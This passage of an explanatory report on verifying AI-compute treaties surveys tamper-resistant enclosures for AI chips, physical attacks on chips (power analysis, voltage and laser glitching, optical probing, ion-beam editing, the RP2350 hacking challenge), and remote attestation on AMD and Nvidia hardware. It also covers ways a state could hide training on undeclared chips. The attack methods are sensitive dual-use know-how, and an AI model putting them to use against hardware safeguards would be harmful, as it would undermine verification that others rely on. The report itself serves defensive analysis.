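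Simpler designs have done worse. IBM's experimental µABYSS system of the mid-1980s used wires wound loosely in epoxy resin. In 2018, the Cambridge researcher Sergei Skorobogatov got through a comparable defence on Vasco's Digipass 270 and exposed its chip while it was still running on battery power. Anderson concludes that decent laboratory technique is enough to defeat this kind of defence.

### Heat and repairs

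An AI chip is much harder to seal than a bank's cryptographic card. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, as much as a small electric heater, and that heat must escape through the enclosure that keeps intruders out. IBM specified its later 4765 module for use only in surroundings between 10 and 35°C.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that the wall could go either between the chip and the metal block that cools it or around both. In the first case, it would have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. In the second, coolant would have to pass through the wall. For air cooling, they suggest filling the openings with a metal-coated foam that blocks any line of sight, and monitoring the foam's shape by radio. For liquid cooling, the liquid inside could circulate in a closed loop and transfer its heat at the boundary, so that no pipe would lead from the outside to the chip. Petrie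 and Aarne offer these as ideas, and no one has shown that they hold up against a skilled attacker.

Repairs may be the harder problem. In its Llama 3 paper, Meta reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed 327 of those (about 78%) to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. That is about 0.14 hardware interruptions per chip per year (327 ÷ 16,000 chips ÷ 54 days × 365 days). The following table applies this rate to enclosures of different sizes and shows how much heat B200s would produce inside them.

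| Enclosure around | AI chips inside | Hardware interruptions per year | Heat from the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| one chip | 1 | 0.14 | 1.2 kW |
| one tray of an Nvidia NVL72 rack | 4 | 0.6 | 4.8 kW |
| one NVL72 rack | 72 | 10 | 86 kW |
| a large data centre | 100,000 | 13,800 | 120 MW |

A sealed rack would have a hardware fault about every five weeks, though the real figure could be higher or lower because the B200 is a different chip from the one Meta used, and Meta's interruptions included problems with cables and other parts. Many of those interruptions needed only a restart, which the owner could do without opening the rack.

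Spare chips could deal with some of the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that one fault in five kills a chip for good. A rack of 72 chips would then lose 8 on average over four years. If the owner kept 8 of the 72 as spares, around four racks in ten would run out within that time, because losses vary from rack to rack. With 13 spares, about 97% of racks would last the four years. But the owner would be paying for 72 chips to use 59 reliably, which adds 22% to the cost of the chips. That is slightly more than the 20% increase that Petrie and Aarne would tolerate even with high-level political backing.

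The usefulness of spare chips also depends on how the chips connect. In an NVL72, every chip communicates through central switches, so the others can keep working if one fails. Google links its AI chips in a grid, where Petrie and Aarne expect a single failure to make routing data difficult. Spare chips also don't help if a pump or a switch fails. By about 2000, the makers of the better bank modules had moved parts that need servicing, such as batteries, outside the sealed core. An AI rack could do the same with its power supplies and perhaps its pumps.

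### Chip, tray, rack or building

Small enclosures make repairs simpler. If the seal goes around a tray, a technician can replace the whole tray without opening anything on site. An enclosure around a single chip can be added early in the supply chain, before anyone has much chance to interfere. Petrie and Aarne expect that tampering with logic at that scale would take advanced tools such as a focused ion beam. But the chip's manufacturer would probably have to design the enclosure, and a new one for each chip model.

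Larger enclosures are quicker to design and deploy, because they don't have to fit a particular chip closely and standard racks have standard dimensions. But an attacker who gets into one rack reaches 72 chips at once, and has more surface to search for a weak spot. Inspectors would also have to supervise repairs, because A could otherwise pass off tampering as maintenance. At Meta's rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips in sealed racks would have 38 hardware interruptions a day. Even if only one in five required a repair inside a rack, inspectors would have to watch seven or eight openings every day.

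The largest enclosure is the building itself. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for protecting AI models against the most capable attackers, calls for shielding against radio emissions, entrances that let one person through at a time, and shielded racks for the systems that process the most sensitive models. These measures rely on the building's owner wanting to keep intruders out. In the treaty case, A owns the building and employs the guards, so B would need its own people or cameras inside.

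Petrie and Aarne favour several layers, such as a sealed chip inside a sealed tray. The outer casing would make it harder for an attacker to position a tool against the inner one.

### Destroying the chip

Erasing the keys doesn't stop A from using the chip for any purpose after leaving the treaty. Petrie and colleagues therefore included an option to disable the chip permanently, and Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do it.

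Capacitors could store a charge during normal operation and release it into the chip as a surge of excessive voltage if someone tampers with it. This needs no change to the chip itself, so a third party could add it to existing hardware. A second option is to scatter thousands or millions of antifuses through the circuitry. An antifuse starts as a gap and becomes a permanent connection when it receives a high voltage. The chip would work only with a certain pattern of connections, which the tamper response would ruin. This is reportedly highly effective, but the chip's designer has to build it in from the start. The third and most experimental option is to coat part of the chip with nanothermite, which burns very hot after a small electrical pulse. Some military devices already keep their memory chips in steel cans with a thermite charge just large enough to destroy the chip without bursting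 the can.

If a device destroys itself when it detects tampering, false alarms can be expensive. Suppose 100,000 chips each have their own enclosure and are worth $30,000, the price Baker and colleagues assumed for an H100. One false alarm per enclosure every thousand years would destroy 100 chips a year, a loss of $3 million on hardware worth $3 billion, which an owner might well accept. One every ten years would destroy 10,000 chips a year, worth $300 million. Designers can make the sensors less sensitive, but then they will miss more real attacks. Anderson describes this as a trade-off between security and robustness, and considers temperature the worst cause of trouble. Temperature alarms are especially difficult to design for AI chips, which heat up and cool down with their workload.

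### Could a state get in anyway?

Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though public literature suggests that this is very hard. They say they can't estimate what it would cost an attacker to defeat each additional device. As the earlier arithmetic showed, that cost largely determines whether an enclosure can restrain a state that openly breaks a treaty.

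Gekker and colleagues report in their July 2026 agenda that leading firms expect to need between a year and a half and four years to develop protection that would hold against states. They cite a five-page chapter by M. Sommerhalder in *Trends in Data Protection and Encryption Technologies* (Mulder, Mermoud and colleagues, 2023), a book that reports a Swiss study from 2022. A firm that started then and needed the full four years would be finishing in 2026, so the estimate is too old to be much of a guide. It also comes from firms, which have an interest in sounding capable.

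It also covers only part of the task, because Gekker and colleagues want a module that holds a complete AI processor. They consider this substantially harder to build than existing hardware security modules, which hold relatively simple chips, and estimate that it is several years from production. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, as an open challenge. Its co-authors include Immler, who had led the work on PUF covers.

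Tamper evidence could be ready sooner. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to AI data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years of work, and that the result could be in use within one to three years. It is the first project in their development plan for FlexHEG, which would cost $10 million to $100 million overall. They left enclosures that could stop an openly hostile state as a possible separate project, and suggested that governments with classified knowledge might be better suited to it.

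Even a finished product would be hard to test against the attackers it is meant to keep out. Gekker and colleagues write that no commercial service can fully simulate a highly resourced state. A government could use its own specialists, but if they found a way in, it could either report the flaw or keep it to use against other countries' chips.

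## Can a chip protect itself once the enclosure is open?

An attacker who has defeated the enclosure, or who has a chip that never had one, can work directly on the silicon. They can measure the chip's power use or radiation, disturb it to cause an error, read its signals optically through the back, or cut and rewire its circuits with an ion beam. The costs in this table are rough and cover only equipment.

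| Method | Equipment and cost | Skill | Does the chip survive? | Is the next chip cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring power or radiation | oscilloscope and probes; hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars | a trained engineer | yes, usually unmarked | yes, though each chip's key needs new recordings |
| Causing errors | a circuit for voltage glitches, hundreds of dollars; a laser system, thousands to over $100,000 | an expert, often for months | usually, but a laser needs an opened package | yes, often by a great deal |
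| Optical reading | a failure-analysis microscope; probably hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, though laboratories rent out time | a specialist | often, with its package opened | partly: the attacker knows where to look, but has to prepare each chip |
| Ion-beam editing | from tens of thousands of dollars second-hand to over $1 million new | a specialist laboratory | sometimes | partly: each chip needs its own edits |

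*Physical Attacks on Tamper Resistance* (2011), a set of slides from the University of Cambridge, describes invasive attacks, which penetrate the chip, as expensive but able to extract almost anything. These attacks also leave evidence or destroy the device. That should worry a covert adversary, whereas measuring the chip's power use may leave nothing for an inspector to find. Petrie and Aarne therefore want FlexHEG devices to be secure against non-invasive attacks, which an attacker can repeat on many chips, but only "resistant" to invasive ones.

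### Power and radiation

A transistor draws a little current when it switches, so a chip's power use and radio emissions depend slightly on the data it is processing. Engineers call these unintended signals side channels. A single recording may look like noise, but a statistical comparison of thousands can reveal a key. This is feasible because the attacker can work on the key in pieces. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try. If each of its 16 bytes affects the power use separately, the attacker has to test only 256 guesses per byte against the recordings, or 4,096 in total.

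The main defence is masking, in which the chip splits each secret number into random parts and computes on them separately. To hide a 7, it might draw a random 4 and store 4 and 3. The next time it might store 9 and 8, whose sum also ends in 7. Neither part reveals anything alone, so the attacker has to combine noisy measurements of both. In theory, if extracting an unmasked key takes 100 recordings, splitting it in two raises that to about 10,000 (100²), and splitting it in three to about a million (100³). This assumes that the parts don't affect each other's signals, which is hard to ensure in a real circuit. Masking also needs extra circuitry and a steady supply of random numbers.

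Chipmakers already sell such protection. ServeTheHome, covering the Hot Chips conference in 2026, reported that AMD's Versal Premium Gen 2 has countermeasures against differential power analysis, the statistical form of this attack.

### Faults, and the RP2350 challenge

An attacker can also disturb a chip while it checks a signature. Petrie and Aarne describe a voltage glitch during secure boot as the most common physical attack on firmware protection. If the glitch works, the chip accepts unapproved firmware.

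Designers can make the chip repeat important checks. If a glitch defeats one check 1% of the time, it would defeat two independent checks once in 10,000 attempts. At one attempt per second, that takes under three hours on average, so repeated checks work best if the chip also varies their timing or locks itself after too many failures. Designers also add sensors that halt the chip when they detect an abnormal voltage.

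Raspberry Pi, the British maker of small computers, tested such defences in public. In August 2024 it launched the RP2350, a cheap microcontroller (a small processor with its own memory) with glitch detectors and hardware for repeating checks. In *Can you hack our new chip*, Raspberry Pi admitted that "everything is hackable given enough time and resources". It offered $10,000 to the first person to retrieve a secret from the chip's one-time-programmable memory, which holds keys and security settings. Nobody succeeded within a month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

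It then received four valid entries, all requiring physical access, as it reported in January 2025 in *Security through transparency*:

- Aedan Cullen disturbed the memory's power supply while the chip was starting, which left its debugging access open whatever the owner had configured. The chip was supposed to detect such faults by rereading a known value. Unluckily, the value that Raspberry Pi had chosen unlocked the chip when it took the place of the real settings.
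- Marius Muench used a voltage glitch to make the processor skip an instruction and run unsigned code. He called it a "multi-month project" with many dead ends.
- Kévin Courdesses ground away part of the package and fired a laser pulse at the back of the chip. This got unsigned code past the signature check without setting off the glitch detectors. He had built the laser system himself on a limited budget.
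- A team from the security firm IOActive used a focused ion beam to read the memory itself. They could tell whether a pair of neighbouring bits contained a 1, but not yet which of the two it was.

Raspberry Pi paid all four the full $20,000. It had also commissioned the security firm Hextree, which found another attack that used electromagnetic pulses. At their most sensitive setting, the glitch detectors caught many voltage glitches but missed enough to leave attacks feasible.

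The company published settings that block Muench's and Hextree's attacks, and a way of storing keys that defeats IOActive's current method. It had no fix for Cullen's or Courdesses's attacks on existing chips, but said a later version of the silicon would probably stop them. It also lowered its estimates of how well its glitch detection worked, how hard it is to cause several faults reliably, and how much a laser attack costs. It then challenged people to break its implementation of AES, a standard encryption method, which it had hardened against power analysis. Raspberry Pi later extended that deadline too, in *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2 into extra time*.

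The RP2350 is not a bank-grade security chip, so these results don't show that better chips would fail as quickly. But its designers had anticipated faults and still missed several routes of attack. *Security through Transparency*, a joint paper on the attacks by Muench, Cullen and colleagues, points out that microcontrollers often provide the root of trust for larger systems.

IOActive's result may also apply well beyond this chip. The RP2350 stores its secrets in antifuses, which are one-way connections, in a memory block that Raspberry Pi bought ready-made. IOActive had tested no other antifuse memory, but Raspberry Pi reported that the technique probably applies to all antifuse memory. Petrie and Aarne would use antifuses to disable an AI chip, and one variant of Petrie's scattered locks would keep its secret keys in them.

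### Reading signals through the back

The wiring on the front of a chip hides most of its transistors, but silicon is transparent to near-infrared light. An attacker who exposes the back can aim a laser at a transistor and measure the reflection, which changes slightly with the voltage.

AMD's 7-series FPGAs are chips whose circuitry the customer sets by loading a configuration file. The customer can encrypt the file to keep the design secret, but the chip has to decrypt it before use. AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026), published in February, reports that Jonas Sander and six colleagues recovered the decrypted data optically. In September, AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (2026) credited Antonio Saavedra with a similar attack at another point in the chip. His attack required unrestricted access to the back of the silicon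 and specialised failure-analysis equipment.

AMD replied to both that such attacks were outside the threat model for these chips, meaning it had never promised to stop them. In September it advised customers at higher risk to consider tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures. That is reasonable advice for most customers, but it means this chip has no defense of its own against such attacks once someone has opened the enclosure.

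In November 2026 AMD announced versions of its Versal chips with what it calls "industry-first built-in protection against silicon backside physical attacks". The press release (TechPowerUp, *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*) describes a second piece of silicon that covers the entire back of the main one and contains sensors. If someone removes or tampers with this layer, the chip won't start. AMD also added a second glitch detector, which is useful because a fault might otherwise make the chip skip that start-up check. Together, the detectors cover glitches that hit two supply voltages at once.

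Outsiders can't test these claims until AMD supplies samples, which it expects to do in the second half of 2027. It expects to start production in the first half of 2028. The fastest of the three models performs up to 369 trillion 8-bit operations a second, less than a fifth of an H100's rate, so it looks more suitable as a guarantee processor than as a chip for training large models. Protecting the AI chip itself in this way would be harder, because the cooler normally sits on the back and the extra layer would have to let the heat through.

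Chips made of several pieces of silicon can also expose data through the connections between those pieces. AMD's *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices* warns that someone who takes apart the package of certain FPGAs can read their unencrypted configuration from these connections, which AMD had treated as internal. Many AI chips combine several pieces of silicon in one package, so their designers would have to decide whether to encrypt the data that passes between the pieces.

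### Cutting and rewiring

An attacker can use a focused ion beam to expose a buried wire, attach a probe to it, or disconnect an alarm. Some security chips have a front shield made of fine wires that carry test signals, and they reset themselves if a signal stops arriving. But a skilled operator may be able to use the beam to build a bypass around a shield wire before cutting it. A front shield also doesn't protect against attacks from the back of the chip.

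In the best-known public demonstration, Christopher Tarnovsky of the security firm Flylogic told the Black Hat conference in February 2010 how he had extracted secrets from an Infineon chip. The chip belonged to the SLE 66 PE family, which included Trusted Platform Modules, the security chips that computers use to protect keys. *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (Wilson, 2010) reported that the work took about nine months. LinuxSecurity's *Infineon SLE66 Chip Cracked By Expert At Black Hat Conference* reported six months and put the price of the electron microscope he used at around $70,000. He also needed the chip itself and an ion-beam workstation, according to GCN's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* (2010). Tarnovsky told GCN that he had informed Infineon about a month earlier and had heard nothing back. Infineon did not immediately reply to GCN either.

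One specialist therefore did this with much less than the $1 million and ten people of RAND's OC3 level. Tarnovsky also told CBS News that his technique would work on every Infineon chip with the same basic design. Someone repeating it would skip most of the months of study but would still have to open and probe each chip.

### Keys that exist only while in use

If a key is never stored, an attacker can't read it from a chip that is switched off. A PUF in the silicon avoids storing the key in much the same way as the covers that Immler and colleagues built. One common type uses memory cells that settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, depending on tiny differences between their transistors. The chip turns the resulting pattern of 0s and 1s into a key, uses the key and then erases it.

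While the chip is using the key, however, the key is an ordinary set of voltages in registers and wires, so power measurements and optical probes work as well on it as on a stored key. The PUF limits the attack to the short time between rebuilding the key and erasing it, which protects the key only if the attacker can't stop the chip's clock during that time.

In 2025 K. Mitard and three colleagues reported a way to do almost exactly that. According to AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs*, they dropped the supply voltage so fast that the transistors could no longer switch, while the memory kept its contents. This froze the chip with its secrets in place and gave the attacker unlimited time to read them. On the AMD Artix 7-series chip they tested, the built-in voltage monitor was too slow to clear the memory. Earlier circuits designed to detect a stopped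 clock also failed.

The researchers also found that a clock monitor with a reset that works without the clock was an effective defence. AMD believes this defence can work but has not confirmed it. The attack could affect any chip that does not erase its secrets when the voltage falls, so a chip with short-lived keys still needs fast sensors.

### Does the attacker have the advantage?

Security engineers often say that a defender has to stop every attack, because an attacker needs only one to succeed. This describes the protection of secrets fairly well. The RP2350 had several defences, and each successful entrant needed only one way around them. A chip that reports to a treaty partner must hold a secret, because it needs an attestation key to sign its reports.

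Petrie argues that the advantage shifts to the defender when the purpose is to lock a chip, because an attacker has to defeat most of the thousands of locks that he proposes scattering across it. Each lock disables the circuit it controls unless it has recently received a signed licence. In the main design, the locks contain only a public key, so there is no secret to extract. Petrie estimates that 10,000 locks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an H100. He adds that the features of advanced AI chips are too small for the common gallium ion beams to resolve, though finer beams exist.

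The argument is sound if the attacker has to defeat the locks one by one. Suppose A has to disable 1,000 locks and each edit succeeds without damaging the chip 99% of the time. The chance that the chip survives all 1,000 edits is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If each edit succeeds 99.9% of the time, the chance rises to 37%, which might be good enough for a state with spare chips. And if all the locks share a design flaw, A may need to find it only once. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs and randomising the timing of their checks, so that one glitch can't defeat all the locks at once.

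Having many chips can also help the defender protect secrets, if every chip has a different key. Suppose an ion-beam workstation takes a week to extract one key. A would then need 200 workstations to copy 10,000 keys in a year of 50 working weeks. At $1 million each, they would cost $200 million. An OC5 budget could cover that, but A would also have to hide 10,000 damaged chips from inspectors. A glitch attack that takes minutes and leaves no mark would be a much greater danger to the treaty.

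We don't know how far these examples apply to a state's laboratory. The chips in the public attacks were cheap or fairly old, with much larger features than a current AI chip, so they may make the attacker's task look too easy. But chipmakers have to examine their newest products, so the equipment improves along with the chips, and intelligence agencies have no reason to publish what they can do with it. Outside researchers also can't test the defences in some military hardware, because governments classify them. Nobody outside those programmes can say whether a state's success rate per edit on a current AI chip is nearer 99% or 99.9%, or whether it can make such edits at all.

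## What does remote attestation prove?

If A doesn't tamper with its chips and every attestation key stays secret, B can trust that a signed report came from a real chip. But the report contains only a few facts, and B still has to work out what follows from them.

Attestation is attractive for treaties because it already exists. Petrie and Aarne estimate that AI chips with built-in FlexHEG hardware would displace older chips in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work on them. Software that uses the secure enclaves in existing processors could be ready much sooner, but it would be only as secure as those processors. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing such software to produce a credible record of how a model was trained.

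### One attestation from start to finish

Chipmakers designed today's server enclaves for customers who rent computers from a cloud company and don't want to trust it with their data. Imagine Lena, who works at a hospital, wants to analyse patients' scans on a server owned by Norlake, a cloud company. She rents a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can share a server with others. Norlake runs the hypervisor, the program that manages the virtual machines. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read everything inside them.

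Norlake's server has an AMD processor with SEV-SNP, a secure enclave for whole virtual machines. It encrypts each machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. But Lena can't see the server, and Norlake could run her program without encryption, or run an altered copy, and tell her that all is well. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from the company Confidential.ai, describe how a customer like Lena can check:

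1. A small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, measures the virtual machine as it loads. It computes a hash, a short number that changes completely if even one bit of the input changes. For each block of memory, it hashes the contents and address together with the previous result, so the final hash depends on every block and on their order. Say that this measurement begins with 9f3a.
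2. Lena sends a fresh random number, such as 8340. Her virtual machine passes it to the Secure Processor and asks for a report.
3. The Secure Processor puts the measurement, the random number, the firmware versions and the chip's identity into a report of about one kilobyte, and signs it with the attestation key.
4. Lena checks the signature and the certificates behind it. A certificate is a signed statement about whose key a public key is. AMD's root key certifies a key for each product family, and that key certifies the attestation key of each chip. Lena uses her own copy of AMD's root public key, because an attacker on the network could send her a false one. She also checks that AMD has not revoked the chip's certificate.
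5. Lena compares the report with what she expects. She worked out beforehand that her program's measurement should begin with 9f3a, and she requires recent firmware and disabled debugging access.

If Norlake had altered the program, the measurement would be different. If it had resent yesterday's report, Lena would find yesterday's random number in it. If it had forged the report, the report would have no signature from an AMD-certified key. When everything matches, Lena sends the scans. To make sure only this virtual machine can read them, she can have it create a new encryption key and include that key's hash in the report.

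In a treaty, B would take Lena's place and A would take Norlake's. The virtual machine might run a program that both sides had approved, such as one that counts the computation A uses for training.

### Keys that change with the firmware

AMD regularly fixes flaws in the Secure Processor's firmware. An attacker might reinstall an old version and use its flaws to steal the attestation key. In AMD's earlier enclaves, each chip had a single fixed key, so the attacker could then forge reports for any version. Starting with its Milan server processors, AMD tried to solve this by giving each chip a different key for each firmware version (Shen and Qin, 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*).

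The keys come from a root seed, a 256-bit secret fixed in the chip. Firmware versions have numbers from 0 to 255. In slightly simplified form, the root seed is seed(255), and the chip hashes it repeatedly to produce the others:

seed(i − 1) = Hash(seed(i)).

Version 5 receives seed(5), which is the root seed hashed 250 times. One more hash gives seed(4), so version 5 can also derive the older keys. AMD allows this so that a chip with newer firmware can still attest as an older version. Version 4 can't derive seed(5), because working backwards from a hash to its input is impossible in practice. Before the updatable firmware runs, the chip's fixed first program erases the seeds that are too new for the installed version and locks the root seed. The full design repeats the process for several layers of firmware, and the final key depends on the version of each.

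Suppose a thief uses a flaw in version 4 to steal seed(4) from Norlake's chip. AMD releases version 5, and Lena stops accepting anything older. The thief can still forge reports for versions 0 to 4, but Lena will reject them. Reinstalling version 4 doesn't help the thief, who only gets seed(4) again.

All this depends on the root seed staying secret. Anyone who has it can compute every other seed and forge reports, even for firmware that AMD has not written yet. A firmware update can't replace the root seed, so if it leaked, customers would have to stop accepting reports from that chip. Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from Milan processors using only software.

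AMD also offers cloud companies another kind of key, whose certificate doesn't reveal which chip signed the report. That may suit a company that wants to keep its hardware private, but B should refuse it, because A could have a few chips sign reports on behalf of many. If the reports identified the chips, B would see the same identities repeated.

### What the verifier has to assume

Asad and colleagues list the assumptions a customer has to take on trust. Lena can accept them much more easily than a rival state can.

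| Assumption | What could happen if it is false | Can B accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| The silicon has no back door | A hidden circuit could leak keys or sign false reports | Not if A's government could influence the maker |
| The maker guards its signing keys well | Someone could certify a key that never belonged to a real chip, and then invent reports | Not if A's government could order the maker to do it |
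| The firmware has no exploitable flaws | An attacker could take over the Secure Processor and sign anything | Only in part: B can demand the latest version, but it may contain undiscovered flaws |
| The cryptography is sound | An attacker could forge signatures, or alter a program without changing its hash | Probably: both sides can study the published methods |
| The host does not physically attack the machine | The host could read or change protected data | No: A is the host |

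The last assumption is odd even in ordinary cloud computing, where the same company usually runs the hypervisor and owns the building. As Asad and colleagues put it, the model distrusts that company as the hypervisor's operator but trusts it as the physical host. This can make sense for Lena. A hacker or a dishonest administrator might get into Norlake's hypervisor, but Norlake has little reason to send engineers with probes to read a hospital's scans. A government hiding a training run has a much stronger reason to physically probe the hardware.

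SEV-SNP, in the primer's words, "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one". Lena no longer has to trust Norlake's software, administrators or other customers, but she relies heavily on AMD. Under a treaty, the United States could accept an AMD report from a Chinese data centre more easily than China could accept one from an American data centre, because the American government might compel AMD to certify a false key.

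### What a valid report leaves open

Even if all five assumptions hold, the measurement only identifies a program. It doesn't show that the program works correctly, and a program with a back door produces an equally valid report. So B has to read the source code, build the program itself, and check that it gets the same measurement. A different compiler version or a date embedded in the file is enough to change the measurement. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* suggests that companies can usually agree on measured programs without full access to each other's source code. It adds that high-assurance uses may still need code review and reproducible builds. A treaty would surely be one of those uses.

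The measurement also covers only what the virtual machine contains when it starts. It does not cover files the machine later loads from a disk or the network, unless the measured program checks them. If someone exploits a flaw in the running program, the measurement does not change.

The attestation report doesn't include the machine's location or owner. The chip's identity lets B recognise the same chip next time, but A might have moved it abroad or handed it to its army in the meantime. Proof-of-location methods would have to supply that information separately.

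B also can't tell from the report whether anyone has opened the case or attached a probe. Newer AMD firmware reports that it has checked for one kind of memory manipulation at start-up, but this check is much narrower than an inspection of the hardware. To detect physical tampering, B would need tamper-evident enclosures and people to inspect them.

A can also withhold a report. SEV-SNP does not guarantee availability, because whoever controls the power switch can turn the machine off. B would then have to decide whether a power cut or a hidden training run explained the missing report.

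### Declared and undeclared work

Attestation is best at supporting claims about what happened. If A says it trained a model with a certain program, the program can write a record of the data and starting weights it used, and include the record's hash in the signed report. B can later check the record against the hash. To check that A kept to a limit on training, B must also know what did not happen, which is much harder.

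Suppose that A and B agree to use no more than 10²⁵ operations to train any one model. A declares a data centre with 10,000 chips, all running an approved counting program. The signed counts for a new model add up to 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and B finds nothing wrong with the reports. But A has another 5,000 chips in a building that B doesn't know about. A copies the model there and trains it for a further 5 × 10²⁴ operations, which takes about 29 days at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip. This brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations and breaks the agreement, even though every report B received was true.

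To detect the hidden chips, B would need a complete register of chips, or evidence that doesn't come from the chips, such as inspections or records of electricity use. Checking signatures more carefully wouldn't help, because the hidden chips never sent any.

A could also misuse the declared chips. Each report describes one virtual machine and doesn't cover what else the server ran before or alongside it. A might stop the counting program every evening, train with ordinary software overnight, and restart it in the morning. B could make this harder by requiring A to account for every hour of every chip's time. A FlexHEG guarantee processor would also help, because it keeps counting no matter which program its chip is running.

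### How Nvidia's AI chips attest

Most of the computation in AI training happens on AI chips, so an enclave in the server's main processor is not enough. Nvidia introduced a confidential computing mode with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and has kept it in the later Blackwell and Rubin generations. According to Nvidia's product page *Confidential AI Solutions*, the mode runs at up to 98% of the speed of unprotected computing, so performance need not be a strong objection to using it.

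The AI chip can't provide this protection alone. Intel (2026) writes in its documentation that a GPU, the type of AI chip Nvidia makes, "is not a complete TEE" (trusted execution environment, or secure enclave). The GPU also needs a host processor with its own enclave, such as AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX.

If Lena moves her analysis to a server with an H100, her scans still arrive first in the virtual machine on the host processor. Nvidia's driver, which runs there, sets up secret session keys with the AI chip. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the virtual machine then encrypts a scan and puts it in a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary memory that both sides can reach. The AI chip copies the scan into a protected region of its own memory and decrypts it there. Results come back the same way. Norlake can see only encrypted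 data in the buffer.

Before sending anything, the virtual machine checks the AI chip's attestation. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed this process in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting communications between Nvidia's software and an H100. The chip derives its attestation key from a secret fixed in the silicon and from measurements of its firmware. A chain of five certificates connects that key to Nvidia's root key. The signed report has room for 64 measurements, which the verifier compares with Nvidia's published reference values. If they all match, the user can allow programs to run on the chip.

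Lena also has to check the virtual machine, which holds her scans and the session keys and can configure the AI chip. If Norlake broke into it, Norlake could read everything while the AI chip continued to produce valid reports. Gu and colleagues therefore conclude that breaking into the virtual machine effectively undermines the AI chip's protection too. Intel's attestation service can check the virtual machine and the AI chip together, but it normally forwards the chip's evidence to Nvidia. Customers can check that evidence locally, though they still need Nvidia's reference values and certificate information.

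B would depend on Nvidia to make the chip, certify its key, and define which firmware is acceptable. Most of that firmware is closed, so B can't inspect the code that the reference values represent. Gu and colleagues also tested the firewall meant to stop the host from reading the chip's control registers, which are small stores for its settings. Of the roughly 4.2 million addresses they tried in confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. Nvidia has not published what most of the registers do, and the researchers asked it to explain why those 1,042 addresses remain accessible.

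The newest systems rely on Nvidia even more. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack combines 72 AI chips and 36 host processors in one protected domain. Nvidia designs both, and Tom's Hardware reports that the Vera host processor includes Arm's enclave technology. Because a failure in either the host or the AI chip can expose the data, having one designer for both would leave B with one fewer company to trust, but B would have no way to avoid trusting Nvidia.

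Nvidia has also added a "bare metal" option for AI companies that rent whole servers. According to Nvidia, the tenant doesn't have to trust the server's owner, but the tenant's own host software and administrators must still be trusted. This could protect a company's model from the server's owner. It would be of little use to B if the tenant were one of A's AI companies, because B would have to trust the people it wanted to check.

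Nvidia's documents differ on whether the protection covers physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal, by which they mean interposers, devices inserted between two components to read the signals passing between them. They exclude "sophisticated" attacks. *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attack among the things the protection does not cover, without distinguishing basic attacks from sophisticated ones.

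The data's exposure also depends on the chip generation. When eight Hopper chips work together in confidential mode, the data passing between them is unencrypted. A reply on Nvidia's developer forum, in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms that a physical attacker could compromise this data, but adds that equipment for reading Nvidia's proprietary connections may be hard to get. Blackwell chips encrypt this traffic. Inside each chip's package, data has to be unencrypted while the chip works on it, though Gu and colleagues note that opening the package could destroy the chip.

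The host's memory is easier to reach because it sits on separate modules outside the processor. Nertney and Mandakolathur include this memory in their promise about interposers, but Asad and colleagues say that SEV-SNP does not protect against attacks on the memory connection. With an AMD host, B would therefore have to treat that connection as a possible way in for A, despite the promise in Nvidia's white paper.

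## How have secure enclaves been broken?

Between late 2024 and October 2025, academic teams published four attacks on secure enclaves that exploited the connection between a server's processor and its memory. The last needed less than $1,000 of equipment and yielded a key for forging reports from current Intel servers. In 2026, two researchers extracted the root secret of an AMD processor without touching the hardware.

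### Why equal data looks equal

An enclave encrypts the data it stores in memory outside the processor. Intel's early enclaves for PCs, called SGX, included a value in the encryption that changed with every write, so the same data looked different each time it was stored. The processor also checked whether anyone had altered the stored data or replaced it with an older copy (a replay).

For every block of memory protected in this way, the processor has to fetch and check extra data. PC enclaves could protect at most 512 megabytes, and servers needed far more. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel dropped the integrity and replay checks in its server enclaves and adopted deterministic encryption, which raised the limit to 1 terabyte. AMD's SEV-SNP also encrypts memory deterministically. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a general trend towards very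 low overhead, even when that means less resistance to physical attack.

With deterministic encryption, the encrypted result depends only on the data, the address and the key. Suppose a program stores YES at some address and the encrypted version is K7Q. Later the program stores NO there, and then YES again. Someone watching the wires sees K7Q, then something different, then K7Q. They can't decrypt K7Q, but they know the program stored the same value twice, and if they learn the value on one occasion, they can recognise it on the other.

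That can be enough to steal a key. A program that signs messages often works through its secret key a few bits at a time. If it takes four bits at a time, each group has only 16 possible values. An attacker who can recognise all 16 in encrypted form could, in principle, read a 256-bit key from 64 observations.

### From BadRAM to WireTap

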